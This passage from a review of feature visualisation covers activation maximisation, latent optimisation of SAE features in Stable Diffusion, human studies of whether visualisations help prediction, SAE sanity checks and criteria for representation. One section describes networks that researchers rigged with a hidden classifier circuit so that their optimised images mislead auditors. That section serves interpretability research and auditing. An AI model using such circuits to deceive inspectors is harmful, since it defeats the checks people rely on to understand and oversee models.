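This is good evidence that the generator doesn't make every unit look normal. But the alterations were obvious, and a generator could still hide a subtler preference. This generator, for example, produced poor images of human and animal faces, and worse images for classifiers whose design differed from CaffeNet's.

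Later versions of the method, including *Diffexplainer* (2024) and *DEXTER* (2025), use Stable Diffusion as the generator and search for a prompt whose images activate the classifier's unit. *Diffexplainer* points out that a GAN restricts the search to patterns that its code can express. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* says that prompts have a similar limit, because many visual features are hard to put into words.

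### Regularisation

Without a generator, the usual way to avoid noise is to subtract a penalty, called a regulariser:

x* = the x that makes a(x) − R(x) largest

R(x) is large for images that look unnatural by some simple measure. A common choice is total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has a total variation of 4, while 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, so this measure penalises noise more than a clean edge. Other regularisers penalise extreme pixel values or blur the image slightly at every step. Randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image before each step can also remove patterns that work only in one exact position.

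These methods mostly correct local texture and colour. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows that an image for a "bell pepper" unit may still contain scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* gets more realistic colours by starting the search from an average of real images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) controls the image's spatial frequencies directly instead of adding a penalty, and *VITAL* (2025) matches the statistics of the network's internal activations to those produced by real images.

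Any regulariser is an assumption about which images are likely. Maximising a(x) − R(x) is the same as maximising exp(a(x)) × exp(−R(x)), and the second factor acts like a prior over images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore argues that the optimised image mixes the unit's meaning with the effects of the regulariser. For example, with a strong enough total variation penalty, any unit would seem to respond to smooth images.

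### How latent visualization by optimization works

A feature in Stable Diffusion can be active at some noise levels and not others. The model has 1,000 noise levels, called time-steps, from almost clean (1) to almost pure noise (1,000). Szokalski and Modrzejewski run the model on its training set and count how often the feature is among the 20 most active at each time-step. They then choose up to three peaks, at least 100 time-steps apart, and make a separate picture for each.

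Next, they make a starting image by steering at every time-step where the feature is ever active:

F ← F + γ m d

Here F is the layer's activations, d is the feature's direction, m is its largest recorded value at that time-step, and γ is the steering strength.

The search starts from this image's compressed (latent) code, z, and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the feature's activation. Searching over pixels instead would take about ten times as long, and the extra layers would add checkerboard patterns.

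The denoising network expects a certain amount of noise at each time-step. If it receives a clean code at a time-step where half the signal should be noise, its activations may not reflect normal use. Before each pass, LVO can therefore mix in fresh random noise ε:

z_noisy = √ᾱ z + √(1 − ᾱ) ε

The time-step determines ᾱ, a number between 0 and 1. If ᾱ is 0.64, for example, the network receives 0.8 z + 0.6 ε.

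The last problem is that the decoder handles only a limited range of values. Codes normally have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so most values lie between −3 and 3. Outside this range, the decoded image becomes oversaturated and overexposed. Szokalski and Modrzejewski add two penalties to prevent this:

range penalty = average of max(0, |z| − 3)²

moment penalty = |mean of z| + |standard deviation of z − 1|

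In the range penalty, a value of 5 contributes 4 to the average, and a value of 2 contributes nothing. The moment penalty also discourages codes whose values all fall within the range but are mostly positive or all nearly equal.

### The experiment

Szokalski and Modrzejewski used the same fine-tuned model as Cywiński and Deja, along with their SAE for objects. The SAE's 20,480 features explain about 82% of the variance in one layer's activations. For comparison, they ran the same kind of search on single channels of that layer, which has 1,280 channels.

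Each search took 100 steps, or about a minute on one graphics processor. Running a search for 1,000 or 2,000 steps added visible fine-grained artefacts. The researchers chose the number of steps and the other settings by eye, changing one group of settings at a time and keeping whatever looked best. They used different settings for channels and SAE features.

| Setting | What it does | Channels | SAE features |
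|---|---|---|---|
| Steering strength γ | Sets how strongly the feature shapes the starting image | 50 | 500 |
| Random transformations | Shift, rotate and rescale the code | Mild | Mild |
| Spectral filtering | Weakens fine detail in each update | On | On |
| Gradient smoothing | Blurs each update, less as the search goes on | 0.5 | Off |
| Total variation penalty | Penalises differences between neighbouring values | 0.5 | Off |
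| Range penalty | Penalises values beyond ±3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moment penalty | Keeps the mean near 0 and the standard deviation near 1 | Off | 0.5 |

Adding noise to match the time-step made some pictures clearer and others worse, so the researchers tried each feature with and without it and reported the better result. This gave every feature two chances to produce a clear picture. When the better picture was made without noise, it shows a response to a kind of input that the network doesn't normally receive at that time-step.

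### Two channels and two features

Szokalski and Modrzejewski describe four cases in detail. They compare each set of optimised images with dataset examples, which are training images that activate the same channel or feature.

| Case | Optimised images | Dataset examples | Highest activation when optimised | Normal activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 25 | Mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur | Dogs, cats, bears and other animals | 14.3 | 3–5 |
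| Channel 1214 | Butterfly shapes at time-step 1, noise at 181 and 401 | Varied, including a butterfly | 11.7 | 2.5–3.5 |
| SAE feature 9984 | Colourful strokes from top left to bottom right | Different subjects arranged along the same diagonal | 10.6 | Up to 3–4 |
| SAE feature 10331 | A human figure at two of three peaks | Human figures in various styles | 6.7 | Not stated |

The strokes for feature 9984 appeared at every peak and with different random seeds. Its activation was 10.6 at time-step 301 and between 7 and 8 at the other peaks. The researchers think someone looking only at the dataset examples would probably miss the diagonal, because the examples have no object or texture in common.

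Feature 10331 was less consistent. Its activation reached 6.7 at time-step 621, 3.4 at 381 and only 1.8 at 121, where the result was a plain image much like the steered starting image. The highest value came at the peak where the feature is least often active, so choosing time-steps by how often a feature is active won't always find its strongest response.

The researchers also show SAE features for cables, roses, waterfall foam and an inward perspective. They conclude that SAE features give much clearer pictures than channels. The examples support this, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Channel 25 could reasonably count as an animal channel, since its pictures contain animal parts and all its dataset examples are animals. Other channels gave recognisable pictures while the researchers were choosing their settings, such as trees and hills for channel 19 and flowers for channel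 30.

### Why steering was less informative

Steering with feature 10331 mostly gave uniform grey-blue images, with no sign of a person. Steering with feature 9984 gave grey-beige images that didn't consistently show a diagonal. Szokalski and Modrzejewski explain that steering shows a feature's later effects, while optimisation shows what activates it.

The explanation is plausible, particularly for feature 9984. A diagonal composition needs objects to arrange, so adding this feature to an empty scene might do very little. The two-pixel RBM showed the same difference between what activates a unit and what the unit produces.

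But this was a weak test of steering, which may have failed because of the particular features, layer or strength. The researchers chose a strength of 500 because it gave useful starting images without fixing the result too firmly. At a strength of 1,000, SAE feature 27 produced a clear image of flowers. Cywiński and Deja also got recognisable artistic styles by steering from an empty prompt, although they used style features from a different layer.

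Even 500 is an extreme setting, because the formula, taken literally, adds 500 times the largest value the feature reached on the SAE's training data. Changing a feature where it is already active in an image, as Surkov and colleagues did, might have been more revealing.

### How much the picture depends on the method

LVO's pictures also depend on steering. Szokalski and Modrzejewski started from random noise for six channels and six SAE features, and all twelve searches ended in noise. By contrast, *SALVE* (2025) uses similar regularisers but starts from random noise when it optimises images for SAE features in a classifier.

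A steered starting image comes from what the feature adds, so the search may only sharpen what is already there. This might have happened with feature 27, where the search gave a faded floral picture but stronger steering had already given flowers without any optimisation. The search probably contributed more for feature 9984, since the steered images lacked a clear diagonal. But the paper describes them in one place as having a pattern of strokes, so the starting images may have helped.

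A simple control would be to start the search for feature 9984 from an image steered with a different feature. If the diagonal strokes still appeared, they couldn't have come from feature 9984's own starting image. The control would also show whether the method tends to draw diagonals. The researchers chose the settings using only six SAE features, and among these, feature 15 produced diagonal green strokes and feature 14 produced diagonal cables.

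Feature 14 also shows how much the regularisers matter. With weak regularisation, the optimised image looked like a muddy crowd, while stronger transformations or a moment penalty produced cables. Szokalski and Modrzejewski prefer the cables because they match the dataset examples, and suggest that regularisation helped the search escape a poor local optimum. Alternatively, the feature could respond to both crowds and cables, or the regularisers could bias the search towards long, smooth shapes. Comparing how strongly the two images activate the feature would help decide between these explanations. However, a match with the dataset examples is weaker evidence that the picture is right if those examples helped to choose the settings.

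A high activation doesn't establish that an optimised input shows what a unit represents. For feature 9984, the optimised value was roughly three times the normal maximum, and the researchers treat this as support for their interpretation. The two channels also reached about three times the top of their normal ranges, but the researchers conclude that the search for those channels found unnatural inputs. Nguyen and colleagues had found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was.

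An image that drives a feature to 10.6 may also differ from the images that drive it to 3. One could stop the search once the activation reaches the feature's normal maximum. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* does something similar when it compares methods, tuning each one so that its images activate the feature about as strongly as the top dataset images do.

The paper also leaves unclear how many features give clear pictures. It says it covers the first 30 channels and the first 30 SAE features, but of the six features it showcases, only feature 14 is in that range. The other five (9984, 10204, 10272, 10331 and 10538) are all within a block that makes up less than 3% of the SAE. The researchers may have looked through a second batch there, but they don't explain how they selected these five or how many they rejected. Testing 100 randomly chosen features, with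 three peaks each, would take about five hours on one graphics processor at a minute per picture.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski acknowledge that they judged the pictures only by eye, because there is no accepted measure of interpretability, and that they tested only one layer of one model. They add that a feature may have several facets and that the quality of the SAE limits the quality of the pictures. No published follow-up appears to have tested LVO on other models.

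They suggest using LVO to trace which earlier features activate a later one. A month later, Mazur and colleagues traced such connections in FLUX.1 schnell, but instead of optimising images, they showed the five prompts that activated each feature most, with a map of where it was active. Each of their transcoders has 49,152 features, and they used a fixed score that favours features with a high peak on some prompts to choose 256 to display.

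## Tests of whether a visualisation shows what a unit represents

Most researchers who made pictures of hidden units judged them by eye. A stricter approach is to have people use the pictures. Someone who has seen a good picture of a unit should predict the unit's behaviour better than someone who hasn't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives this as a formula:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

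The second term is needed because people can often guess correctly without help. Most experiments of this kind used networks that classify photographs, so their results only partly apply to generators.

### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested pictures made by activation maximisation for channels of Inception V1, an image classifier. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that barely activate it, then judged which of two new photographs activates it more. In some trials the example images were optimised, and in others they were photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

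In the first experiment, ten people answered correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without any examples, they scored close to the chance level of 50%, so the explanation utility was roughly 0.3 for optimised images and 0.4 for photographs. When they were right, people also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

A second experiment, with 23 people, gave 72% and 91% for the same display. With only one strongly activating image, the figures fell to 64% and 73%. Many papers print just one picture per unit, so these lower figures may be closer to how well their readers would do. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't.

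The comparison gives photographs an advantage, since the images in the question are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to explain how units respond to natural images. That seems fair, but a participant could answer correctly by matching backgrounds or other content that tends to appear with the feature the unit responds to. Ruling this out requires changing part of an image and leaving the rest alone.

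### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a square patch of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it reduced it least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. For a unit that responds to dogs' eyes, covering the eyes should reduce the activation far more than covering the tail.

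The participants were 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. Crowd workers were right 60% of the time without example images, 67% with optimised ones, and 66% to 67% with photographs or other kinds of example. The explanation utility was therefore only about 0.07. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have been right 63% of the time. The two researchers, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

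These results count against the usual argument for optimised images, that they isolate the cause of a unit's activity while photographs mix it with whatever else is in the scene. However, a square patch is imprecise, since it might cover half of an eye and some of the background.

The group that sees no pictures is essential because people can sometimes answer well without them. For a later study with 191 people, *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* first ran a pilot. With one way of placing the patches, the control group was right 83% of the time. The units in that study stood for whole classes of object, so people could presumably tell that covering the object would matter.

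### Larger networks and harder questions

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph choice task on nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. With photographs as examples, people chose correctly around 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than Inception V1, which was almost ten years old.

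In the earlier tests, the two photographs in each question were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. When the researchers instead used photographs from the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation, performance dropped sharply with photographs as examples and fell almost to chance with optimised images. Only about one image in a hundred activates a unit more than an image at the 99th percentile, so the high-end photographs still activated the unit strongly. The example images therefore helped people recognise a unit's most extreme inputs, but helped much less with other inputs that activated it strongly.

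Human experiments are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed an automatic score that correlates well with the human results. However, any score fitted to this task shares its faults, and Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a serious one when they replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the exact middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, probably by using the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong answer.

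This reverses the ranking of the two networks. ResNet-50 scored higher in the 2023 study, with 83% compared with 80% for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own baseline, compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

Colin and colleagues used tasks that people could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. People saw an optimised image, nine photographs and heatmaps for a sparse autoencoder feature. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. A click scored 50 at a place with average activation and 100 at the most active place.

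Median click scores ranged from 71 to 86 across six networks and 377 participants, so people learned something from the displays. But the study can't show how much they learned from the optimised image, because everyone saw all three kinds of evidence together.

People were most confident in the descriptions of features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, but these features had the lowest click scores. This is a reason to distrust researchers' sense that they understand units after looking through pictures of them.

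### Networks altered to mislead

A clear, consistent picture can also misrepresent the unit. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks whose optimised images are unrelated to how their units respond to photographs.

Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers add a small classifier, E, which gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced during optimisation. They then wire up three more units, using a large constant k. The arrangement amounts to this:

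B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = ReLU(B + C)

Suppose k is 100 and a photograph gives F = 8 and D = 3. E is 1 for the photograph, so D − kE is negative and B is 0, while C and A are both 8. Unit A therefore has the same activation as the feather unit, F. During optimisation E is 0, so the same values of F and D give B = 3, C = 0 and A = 3. Because A matches the doughnut unit, D, throughout optimisation, the search produces an image of a doughnut.

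E can easily distinguish photographs from the images produced during optimisation, because optimisation starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. It was right 99.49% of the time. When the researchers added such a circuit to every last-layer unit of Inception V1, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could make each unit's visualisation show another unit's picture or the *Mona Lisa*.

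A visualisation can also be manipulated without a classifier. Optimised images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so the manipulation can use an added unit that stays at zero until the activation exceeds the range seen with photographs. In a ResNet-50, this made all 512 channels of a layer produce nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy.

Nobody expects ordinary training to produce these exact circuits, but they matter to an auditor examining a network someone else supplied. They also show that the region beyond the natural range can be unrelated to everything below it. The optimised images for channels and features in Stable Diffusion came from that region, since they reached about three times the normal maximum.

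### Do optimised images and photographs take the same path?

Geirhos and colleagues next looked for a similar separation in an unaltered network. If an optimised "cat" image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do.

The test used last-layer units of Inception V1, because each corresponds to a known class. It compared activation patterns at every layer by rank correlation, then rescaled the result. A score of 1 means the optimised image is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other. A score of 0 means it is only as similar to them as photographs of other classes are.

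The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a cat picture made by optimisation was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of aeroplanes or pizza were. The scores rose in the last third.

A score of 0 is harder to reach than it sounds, because photographs of different classes already share a great deal, such as natural lighting and smooth backgrounds. An optimised image that lacks these features but contains the right paws and ears could score near 0, because the similarity it gains from the paws and ears would offset what it loses elsewhere. Comparing it with optimised images for other classes would separate the two effects. Geirhos and colleagues present the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a picture. They recommend using optimised images to explore a network and come up with ideas, not to confirm them.

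### What a maximum says about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that optimised images can't be reliable in general. They model a unit as a function f of an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. A user is told which images give the lowest and highest values of f, and what those values are, and must then predict f for a new image.

A guess halfway between the minimum and the maximum is off by at most half the range. By the theorem, no method can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user knows that f is a neural network or that f never decreases when a pixel gets brighter. For any function, there is another with the same extremes that makes the prediction fail.

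Two units can respond differently to the same image yet have identical visualisations. For example, let f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of ink at two pixels. Both units are lowest, at 0, for a blank image and highest, at 1, when both pixels have full ink, so their visualisations are the same. But an image with full ink only at pixel 1 gives 0.9 for f and 0.1 for g. Partial rules, which discard the sizes of the weights, also fail to distinguish such units.

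For simple units, this result depends on the limits on pixel values. If the search instead keeps the norm of the image fixed and allows negative values, as Erhan and colleagues did, the best image for a unit like f is proportional to its weights. That image and the function's two extreme values then determine the function completely. For deeper units, they do not determine the function even under this constraint.

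The theorem also concerns guarantees for every function in a class, including many that training would never produce. It assumes a user who sees only the two extreme images, whereas Borowski's participants saw nine of each kind and knew a lot about photographs. Their above-chance scores are therefore consistent with the theorem, which implies that the method used to make a picture is not a reason to trust it, though a given picture may still be informative.

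If the user also knows that the unit's response changes only slowly as the image changes, the visualisation is guaranteed to show whether a new image's response is nearer the top or the bottom of the unit's range.

### What one picture leaves out

Even a correct picture of the input that activates a unit most strongly can miss most of what the unit does. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, explain this with two kinds of cell in the visual cortex. Both respond to stripes of a certain width and angle. A simple cell needs the light and dark stripes to be in particular places, while a complex cell responds wherever they fall, so it is invariant to their position, or phase.

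A standard model of the complex cell adds the squares of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. At phase φ their outputs are cos φ and sin φ, and cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, so the response is the same at every phase. Real cells vary somewhat with phase. In a more realistic model, the response peaks at one phase but stays above 80% of its maximum at all the others. Activation maximisation finds that peak and produces a single striped patch, just as it does for the simple cell, so the image doesn't show the complex cell's most important property, that it responds strongly at every phase.

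Starting the search from several random images doesn't reliably help, because most of the searches reach the same maximum. Erhan and colleagues found that most of their nine starts led to one pattern, but the unit could still have responded almost as strongly to many other images.

Cadena and colleagues search for a whole batch of images at once:

objective = sum of activations + α × (how natural the images are) + λ × (smallest distance between any two)

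They use the smallest distance rather than the average because a batch made up of only two groups of near-copies can still have a high average distance. They raise λ as far as possible while keeping the average activation above 90% of the maximum.

In the early layers of VGG-19, an image classifier, this revealed a lot of invariance. In one layer, the images could become 2 to 100 times as different from each other with at most a 10% loss of activation. Some units responded to a texture anywhere in the image. Others responded to a shape only in one place, but still did so when its colour and size changed. ResNet-50, which was trained on the same photographs, had hardly any units that responded to a texture anywhere, a difference that single images would not have shown.

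The researchers repeated the test on a copy of VGG-19 with random weights and found far less invariance, so training had produced the invariance seen in the original network. Few visualisation studies include this control.

### Readable features in random networks

The same control has also raised problems for SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. A second language model then described each feature from the texts that activated it. The feature's score depended on how well that model could use the description to tell correctly marked words from incorrectly marked ones.

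For the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word that is easy to describe. When the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random code, scores fell almost to chance.

Trained and random networks did differ in how many words a feature covered. In trained networks, features in later layers spread their activity over more words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few. A readable description therefore doesn't show that the network learned the feature. It is more persuasive when it describes something that a random network couldn't pick out.

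In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, they froze the feature directions at their random starting values. In another, they froze the encoder at its random starting values, so chance largely determined what activated each feature. In a third, they let the directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or above.

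| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Readability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The third version, "soft-frozen", is less random than its name suggests. Its directions can still learn a lot, because a cosine of 0.8 allows them to turn by about 37 degrees. A direction that started at right angles to a real feature could reach a similarity of 0.6 to it. Even so, these scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has found the network's own features.

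A test on artificial data shows this more directly because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four kinds of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which Surkov and colleagues used for their diffusion features, recovered 43%. In this test, TopK also mostly found the common features and missed the rare ones.

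### Which results carry over to generators

Arguments that treat a unit as a function of its input apply unchanged to diffusion models, where a feature is a function of a noisy image code, a prompt and a time-step. One optimised code can hide the feature's invariances, and the theorem applies to the feature if the code's values are bounded, because neither argument assumes that the network is a classifier.

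The accuracy figures from the human studies do not apply to generators, because they measure how well people predict a unit's response to a photograph, whereas researchers studying a generator often mainly want to know what a unit adds to the image. A suitable experiment would show people the visualisation of a unit, then two images made from the same random numbers, one with that unit switched off and the other with a different unit switched off, and ask which was which. A control group would answer without seeing the visualisation.

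Some work on generators already comes close to testing whether a visualisation shows what a unit represents. Bau and colleagues chose 20 units by looking at their top images, and ablating those units removed visible flaws from the generated images, so the pictures led to a correct prediction about an intervention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines "debugging utility" as the gain in the chance of fixing an error when one has the explanation. Comparing the chosen units with 20 random ones gives a rough measure of that gain. Surkov and colleagues tested whether captions predict where features in SDXL Turbo are active. Neither test covers the typical picture of a typical unit, and flaws may be easier to recognise than most concepts.

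The misleading circuits affect some methods more than others because they must distinguish visualisation from ordinary operation. This is easy with optimised codes and very strong steering. It is hard with images that the generator produces in normal use, sorted by how strongly they activate a unit, although Geirhos and colleagues note that people have found ways to manipulate example images too. The path check would be simple to run on a diffusion model by adding the same amount of noise to an optimised code and to real images that activate the feature, then comparing the activations in each layer.

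The right random baseline depends on the network and the test. A GAN with random weights draws no doors, so a "door" unit has nothing to match. A randomised denoising network can still receive noisy codes of real photographs, and an SAE could probably find readable features for colours and simple textures in it. Pictures of what activates a feature therefore need this control. Steering tests need it less, because an untrained network can't draw a door whatever one adds to its activations. But a partly random SAE on a trained generator might steer quite well, as it did in the language model, and comparing it with a fully trained SAE would show how much the steering depends on the learned features.

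### Three criteria for representation

These tests measure different things, and it isn't obvious which of them a unit must pass to count as representing doors. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria in "Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing" (2023). As *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets them out, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

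Suppose a hypothetical unit in the denoising network of a diffusion model that draws buildings is most strongly activated by images that all show doors. A denoising network is convenient for this example because researchers can give it a noisy photograph, and whether the photograph contains a door doesn't depend on the network.

One test measures how much information a unit's state gives about a feature, such as a door. Suppose researchers add noise to 500 photographs with doors and 500 without, and the unit is on for 450 of the photographs with doors and 50 of the others. Learning the unit's state then removes about 0.53 bits of the one bit of uncertainty about whether a photograph has a door. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) links this idea of information to probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations.

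A unit can carry information about doors without representing them, just as smoke carries information about fire without representing it. The unit might also respond to walls at street level, where doors usually are. A test that compares its responses to photographs with and without doors should therefore include copies of the photographs with doors in which the door has been painted out.

One can test whether the network uses a unit to draw doors by changing the unit's value. In the 450 photographs with doors in which the unit is on, one sets it to its usual value for a wall and lets the network finish the image. If 300 doors disappear, compared with ten when one changes a random unit in the same way, the network depends on the unit to draw doors. The windows and trees should stay as they were. Otherwise the unit might control something general that doors need, such as contrast. One should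 also try the reverse, setting the unit to its usual value for a door on a bare wall.

**Misrepresentation.** Suppose 40 of the 50 photographs without doors in which the unit was on have an arched window, and in 30 of these the finished image has a door in place of the window. Suppose also that setting the unit to its value for a wall brings back the window in 25 of those 30. In those 25 cases, the unit wrongly signalled a door and the network drew one.

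If the unit represents "door or arched window", its activation was not a mistake. The way later layers use the unit helps test that description. "Door" is the better description if they turn the signal into a door, but "arched opening" would be better if they had drawn arched windows correctly with the unit on. The top images couldn't have settled this, since they all showed doors.

The third criterion, misrepresentation, is controversial. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of information, a state carries the information that there is a door only if there is one, so information alone can't be false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that other accounts drop this requirement. Harding thinks the concept of misrepresentation is useful because it explains a system's failures, as representation explains its successes. *Representation in large language models* replies that even a mostly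 inaccurate representation can lead to success. For example, an animal that flees from every rustle is usually wrong about predators but may live longer because it flees. Accuracy and error alone therefore don't explain how well a system does, and the paper leaves misrepresentation out of its own criteria. Even if that is right, the test is worth running, because a unit's mistakes can show whether it represents "door" or "arched opening".

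A GAN that generates images from random numbers has no input photograph against which to check a unit's activity. A door unit in such a network is more like an instruction to draw a door than a report that one is present. When Bau and colleagues switched on door units in the sky and no door appeared, this was a failed instruction rather than a false report. In a text-to-image generator, the prompt could serve as the standard, though a mismatch between a unit's activity and the prompt may come from a fault in how the network follows prompts rather than an error about doors.

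### The objection that meaning lies in groups of units

Single units may be the wrong thing to visualise, because a network can represent a concept with a combination of units. Suppose a door raises units 1 and 2 by 1 each, and a window raises unit 1 by 1 and lowers unit 2 by 1. Unit 1 responds equally to both, so even an accurate picture of it would show a mix of doors and windows, and the unit would seem to have no clear meaning. Adding the two units gives 2 for a door and 0 for a window, which distinguishes them. Real networks may spread a concept over hundreds of units.

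Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel accept that their study assumes single units carry the features. They argue that studying single units can't be entirely misguided, because people did better than chance, but they grant that this doesn't exclude other kinds of coding. The result can't support a stronger claim, because in the example above, someone who had seen pictures for unit 1 would also do well at telling doors from trees.

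A better reply is that Harding states the criteria for a pattern of activations, which can involve any number of units. One can record the sum of units 1 and 2, change it, and look for its errors just as one would for a single unit. Every experiment in this section would work with a direction in place of a unit, which is why Colin and colleagues ran theirs on SAE features.

It is then hard to choose the group. An SAE gives several thousand candidates, but *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that the features it learns depend on the random numbers that training starts from. The researchers matched the features of separately trained SAEs as closely as possible and found that many had no counterpart. Smaller SAEs, and SAEs trained on smaller networks, shared more of their features. The unmatched features were often easy to interpret, so a single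 SAE probably misses many interpretable features.

Even if there is no fact about which groups are the real ones, different groupings can both be right, just as two people can correctly describe a building by its rooms or by its materials. If a feature predicts doors in new images, changes doors and little else when altered, and accounts for some of the network's mistakes about doors, it has passed the tests whether or not a second SAE would have found it. Passing them doesn't show that the feature is the only place in the network where doors are represented, or that a list of such features is complete.
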